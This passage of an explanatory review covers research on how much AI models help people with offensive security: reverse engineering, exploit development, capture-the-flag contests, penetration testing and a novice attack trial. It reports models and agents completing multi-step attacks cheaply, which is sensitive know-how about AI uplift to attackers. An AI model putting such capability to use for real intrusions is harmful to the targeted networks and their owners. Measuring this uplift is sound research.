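There is also reason to expect teams to do better at building exploits than at decision tasks. In a decision task, a person may overrule a model that is right or follow one that is wrong, and may never find out. An exploit developer can run the exploit and see whether it works, so a bad suggestion wastes time but needn't spoil the final result.

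### Reverse engineering with a model's help

Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026), in *Decompiling the Synergy*, tested people with and without a model on reverse engineering, which means working out what a compiled program does without its source code. They recruited 24 experts, who averaged six years' experience, and 24 novices, who averaged two. Each person analysed two programs and had a model's help with one, chosen at random. One program was a server with its own encrypted protocol, and the other managed encrypted files. Participants had to explain how an attacker could read a protected file, and they could not run the program or use a debugger.

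Two researchers scored each explanation out of 8. The "understanding rate" was this score divided by the minutes taken. With a model's help, the novices' average rate rose by about 98%, while the experts' rate barely changed.

The size of the novices' gain is uncertain. The 98% figure compares about 0.07 points a minute with the model to 0.04 without it, but elsewhere the paper gives novices' average without the model as 0.06, which would make the gain much smaller. Basque and colleagues also say that novices with a model matched the experts, because they found no significant difference between the two. With only 24 people in each group, they could easily have missed a real difference.

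The model seems to have shifted experts' effort between functions without reducing the total. Experts took less than half as long with a model as without one on four functions that implemented well-known algorithms, such as a standard text encoding, but at least three times as long on two functions with custom logic. A new defence is closer to custom logic than to a standard algorithm, so this result fits the idea that models help least with unfamiliar material.

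The model also introduced errors. Three participants reported a nonexistent buffer overflow after the model suggested it, and each spent more than twice the usual time on the function that supposedly contained it. People who often asked the model to find vulnerabilities understood the programs less well, though they may have asked because they were already stuck. Help from the model changed the kind of mistake people made more than the number, as 20 of the 96 explanations contained a misunderstanding, ten written with a model and ten without.

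The participants could choose from five models, with GPT-4o as the default. No model worked alone, so the study measured augmentation but not synergy. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), a controlled study of defenders, has the same limitation. Each participant repairs two vulnerable programs by hand and two with a model's help.

### Models on the same two programs

In October 2026, some of the same researchers tested models without people. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the same two programs and analysis tool, and ran each model five times on each program. The table shows average scores out of 7 for the 48 people and four of the models.

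| | Server | File manager |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10 people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Middle 28 people | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Bottom 10 people | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |

GPT-5.5 Pro, Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 took about 11 minutes per program, while the top people averaged 75 minutes on the server and 47 on the file manager. Finding no significant difference in scores would not show that the models and the top people were equal, so Doria and colleagues tested whether the data ruled out a model being more than one point worse. The data ruled this out for these three models on both programs.

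The scores still can't be combined with the earlier study's to calculate synergy. The teams used GPT-4o and other models from the same period, while the models tested alone were newer. The "people" in the table also seem to include some who had a model's help, because the researchers ranked all 48 participants on each program. And both programs were public before some of the models finished training, so those models may have been trained on them.

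Even a better-matched experiment could have shown little synergy. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 6.8 out of 7 on the server, so a perfect team could have beaten it by only 0.2 points. A test of synergy needs tasks at which both the people and the model often fail.

The models and the people worked very differently. On the server, the strongest models typically made 82% of their moves by jumping to an unconnected part of the program, compared with 7% for the top people. People usually returned to functions they had already looked at, while the models usually opened new ones. People and models might therefore miss different things, in which case a team could do better than either alone, but they could also make the same mistakes despite working differently.

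### A trial with less skilled attackers

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial run at the research institute RAND for the UK AI Security Institute. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 novices and technically trained people attempted three multi-step attacks. Half of them could use models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

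Most differences were too small to be statistically significant. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. Safety rules may have reduced the benefit, because half the people with AI had at least one request refused.

The trial studied people below expert level, so it did not test what experts add. Its results are still consistent with those of Basque and colleagues, in that novices gained more than people who already had some skill.

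### Teams and agents in hacking contests

Contests add a scoreboard and new challenges, though they give researchers less control over who uses AI. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied a 24-hour university contest with 17 new capture-the-flag challenges. Of the 95 competitors, 41 joined the study and could use a chat assistant running Claude models. The researchers also ran the same models without people, using four agent programs.

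The best agent, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 12 of the 17 challenges for about $95. It scored 4,900 points, enough for second place among the human teams. At least some of the teams it beat had access to the same model through the assistant, so on this measure their synergy was negative.

One reason is that many people added very little. They had said beforehand that they would work with the assistant step by step, but the most common approach was to paste in the whole challenge and ask for a solution. When the assistant suggested a command, they typically returned the output within 23 seconds, and they rejected fewer than 1% of its commands. The person who wrote the challenges thought these users were serving as an interface between the model and the computer, a job that an agent does faster.

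Users who knew how to work with AI succeeded in 62% of their tasks, compared with 27% for other users. The strongest users also told the model what they had noticed and what they suspected. For example, one high-scoring team pointed out that a server's delays in replying seemed deliberate.

Tang and colleagues then asked the best agent's developers to help it with the five challenges it had failed. The agent solved two more and reached 5,700 points, more than any human team or the agent alone had scored. On one of the two, it had wasted its budget trying to run a program with a graphical window on a machine that had no display. A person told it to read the code instead, gave it a file that a firewall had blocked, and later suggested looking at more of the program.

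The set-up favoured the team, which may explain some of the apparent synergy. The developers helped only with challenges that the agent had already failed, so the score could not go down. They also knew their own agent unusually well. The agent had already had up to three attempts at each challenge, but nobody gave it another attempt without help to see whether it would have solved the same two. Supplying a blocked file was useful, but it did not require security expertise.

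The contest also shows how easily a poor agent program can create the appearance of synergy. Sonnet 4.5 solved 12 challenges in the best program and three in the worst. If the researchers had used the worst program to test the model alone, the team's lead would have been 11 challenges instead of two.

### NeuroGrid's mixed teams

In November 2025, the training company Hack The Box ran a much larger contest called NeuroGrid, with 36 challenges over 72 hours. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that 958 human-only teams and 120 "AI teams" took part. People supervised the AI teams, so the contest compared mixed teams with people alone and did not test models working alone.

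About 73% of the AI teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the human-only teams, according to OODA Loop's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*. Help Net Security's later report, *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, says AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of human-only teams overall, but 1.69 times among the top 5%. One human-only team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI team solved 32.

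That last result is weaker evidence for human skill than it sounds because there were eight times as many human-only teams. The best of 958 teams will usually beat the best of 120, even when the two groups are equally good.

It isn't clear who gained most from AI. The smaller advantage in the top 5% suggests that AI helped strong teams least. But IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that experienced teams made large gains and less skilled ones did worse with AI. This is the opposite of what Basque and colleagues found. The two reports on the contest may have divided the teams differently. Using an agent well may also take more skill than asking a chat assistant to explain a function, which would help explain the difference from the reverse-engineering study.

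The NeuroGrid teams were not randomly assigned, so the AI teams may have been stronger to begin with. In a 2026 contest run by the same company, 17 of the top 25 teams had an AI agent, but Help Net Security notes that the company does not claim the agents were the reason they ranked so high.

### People and agents as rivals

Other studies compare people with agents but include no teams. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) tested an agent system called ARTEMIS against professional penetration testers, whom organisations hire to break into their networks. ARTEMIS and the professionals all attacked the same live network. ARTEMIS performed well against the professionals and cost far less.

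The conditions were more realistic than in a puzzle contest but still unusual. The professionals had up to ten hours of active work, while most such tests last one to two weeks. The network's staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally block. The sample was also too small for reliable statistical comparisons.

*Cybersecurity AI* (2025), written by the developers of a competing agent, describes a contest between human teams and AI teams on 20 cryptography and reverse engineering challenges. The agent solved 19 and came first among the AI teams. It was sixth overall after three hours, when its developers paused it.

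Both comparisons measure H and A but not T, so we can't calculate augmentation or synergy from either. An agent that beats a professional might do even better with that professional's help, or the help might slow it down.

### How the results age

RAND's trial was out of date within months. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The prompts contained no real security knowledge, and people stepped in only when a process got stuck. The agent solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. People using 2025 chatbots had struggled for up to eight hours and almost never completed the harder challenges.

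One agent used progress that an earlier agent had left on the target, so some of the times and costs may be too low. The agent could also run its own commands, unlike a chatbot, so the improvement came from the tools as well as the models. Even so, these challenges can no longer show any synergy between people and current agents, because the agents already have a success rate of 100%, which no team can beat.

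Augmentation can keep growing while synergy disappears. The table uses invented figures, with people alone always at 50%.

| Model | Model alone | Team | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 60% | 10 points | 10 points |
| Middle | 60% | 65% | 15 points | 5 points |
| Late | 90% | 90% | 40 points | 0 points |

People gain more from AI with the late model than with any earlier one, but only by letting it do the work. In a study that measured only this gain, called augmentation, collaboration would appear to keep improving.

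Harder tasks can bring synergy back, because the model starts failing again. If Calif is right about what models find difficult, getting past new defences may be among the tasks where human help stays useful longest. But only an experiment with a current model could show this. Basque and colleagues, for example, measured how experts did with help from GPT-4o and other models of that time, and there is little reason to expect the same results with a model that now matches their best participants without help.

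### Experts, a current model and a new defence

No published controlled study appears to have tested experts working with a current model against a new mitigation. Basque and colleagues studied experts working with older models, on a task that did not include building an exploit. Tang and colleagues compared agents with and without help, but on contest puzzles.

One reason may be the number of attempts required. For comparing two success rates p₁ and p₂, a standard approximation gives the number of attempts needed in each group:

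n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 7.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting the 15 points of augmentation in the first example, from 50% to 65%, takes about 170 independent attempts per group, while the five points of synergy, from 60% to 65%, take nearly 1,500.

A large effect would take far fewer attempts to detect. If a model alone got past a new defence 20% of the time and a team did so 50% of the time, about 36 attempts per group would be enough. Calif's claim that Mythos Preview couldn't have done the work alone implies a difference at least that large.

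Even 36 attempts would be expensive if each were like Calif's, which took three researchers six days. That is up to 18 days of expert time per attempt, so the team group alone could need about 650 days. Smaller tasks built around planted bugs would cost less. The model working alone should also get extra runs worth as much as the experts' time, because otherwise the team might win just because it had a larger budget.
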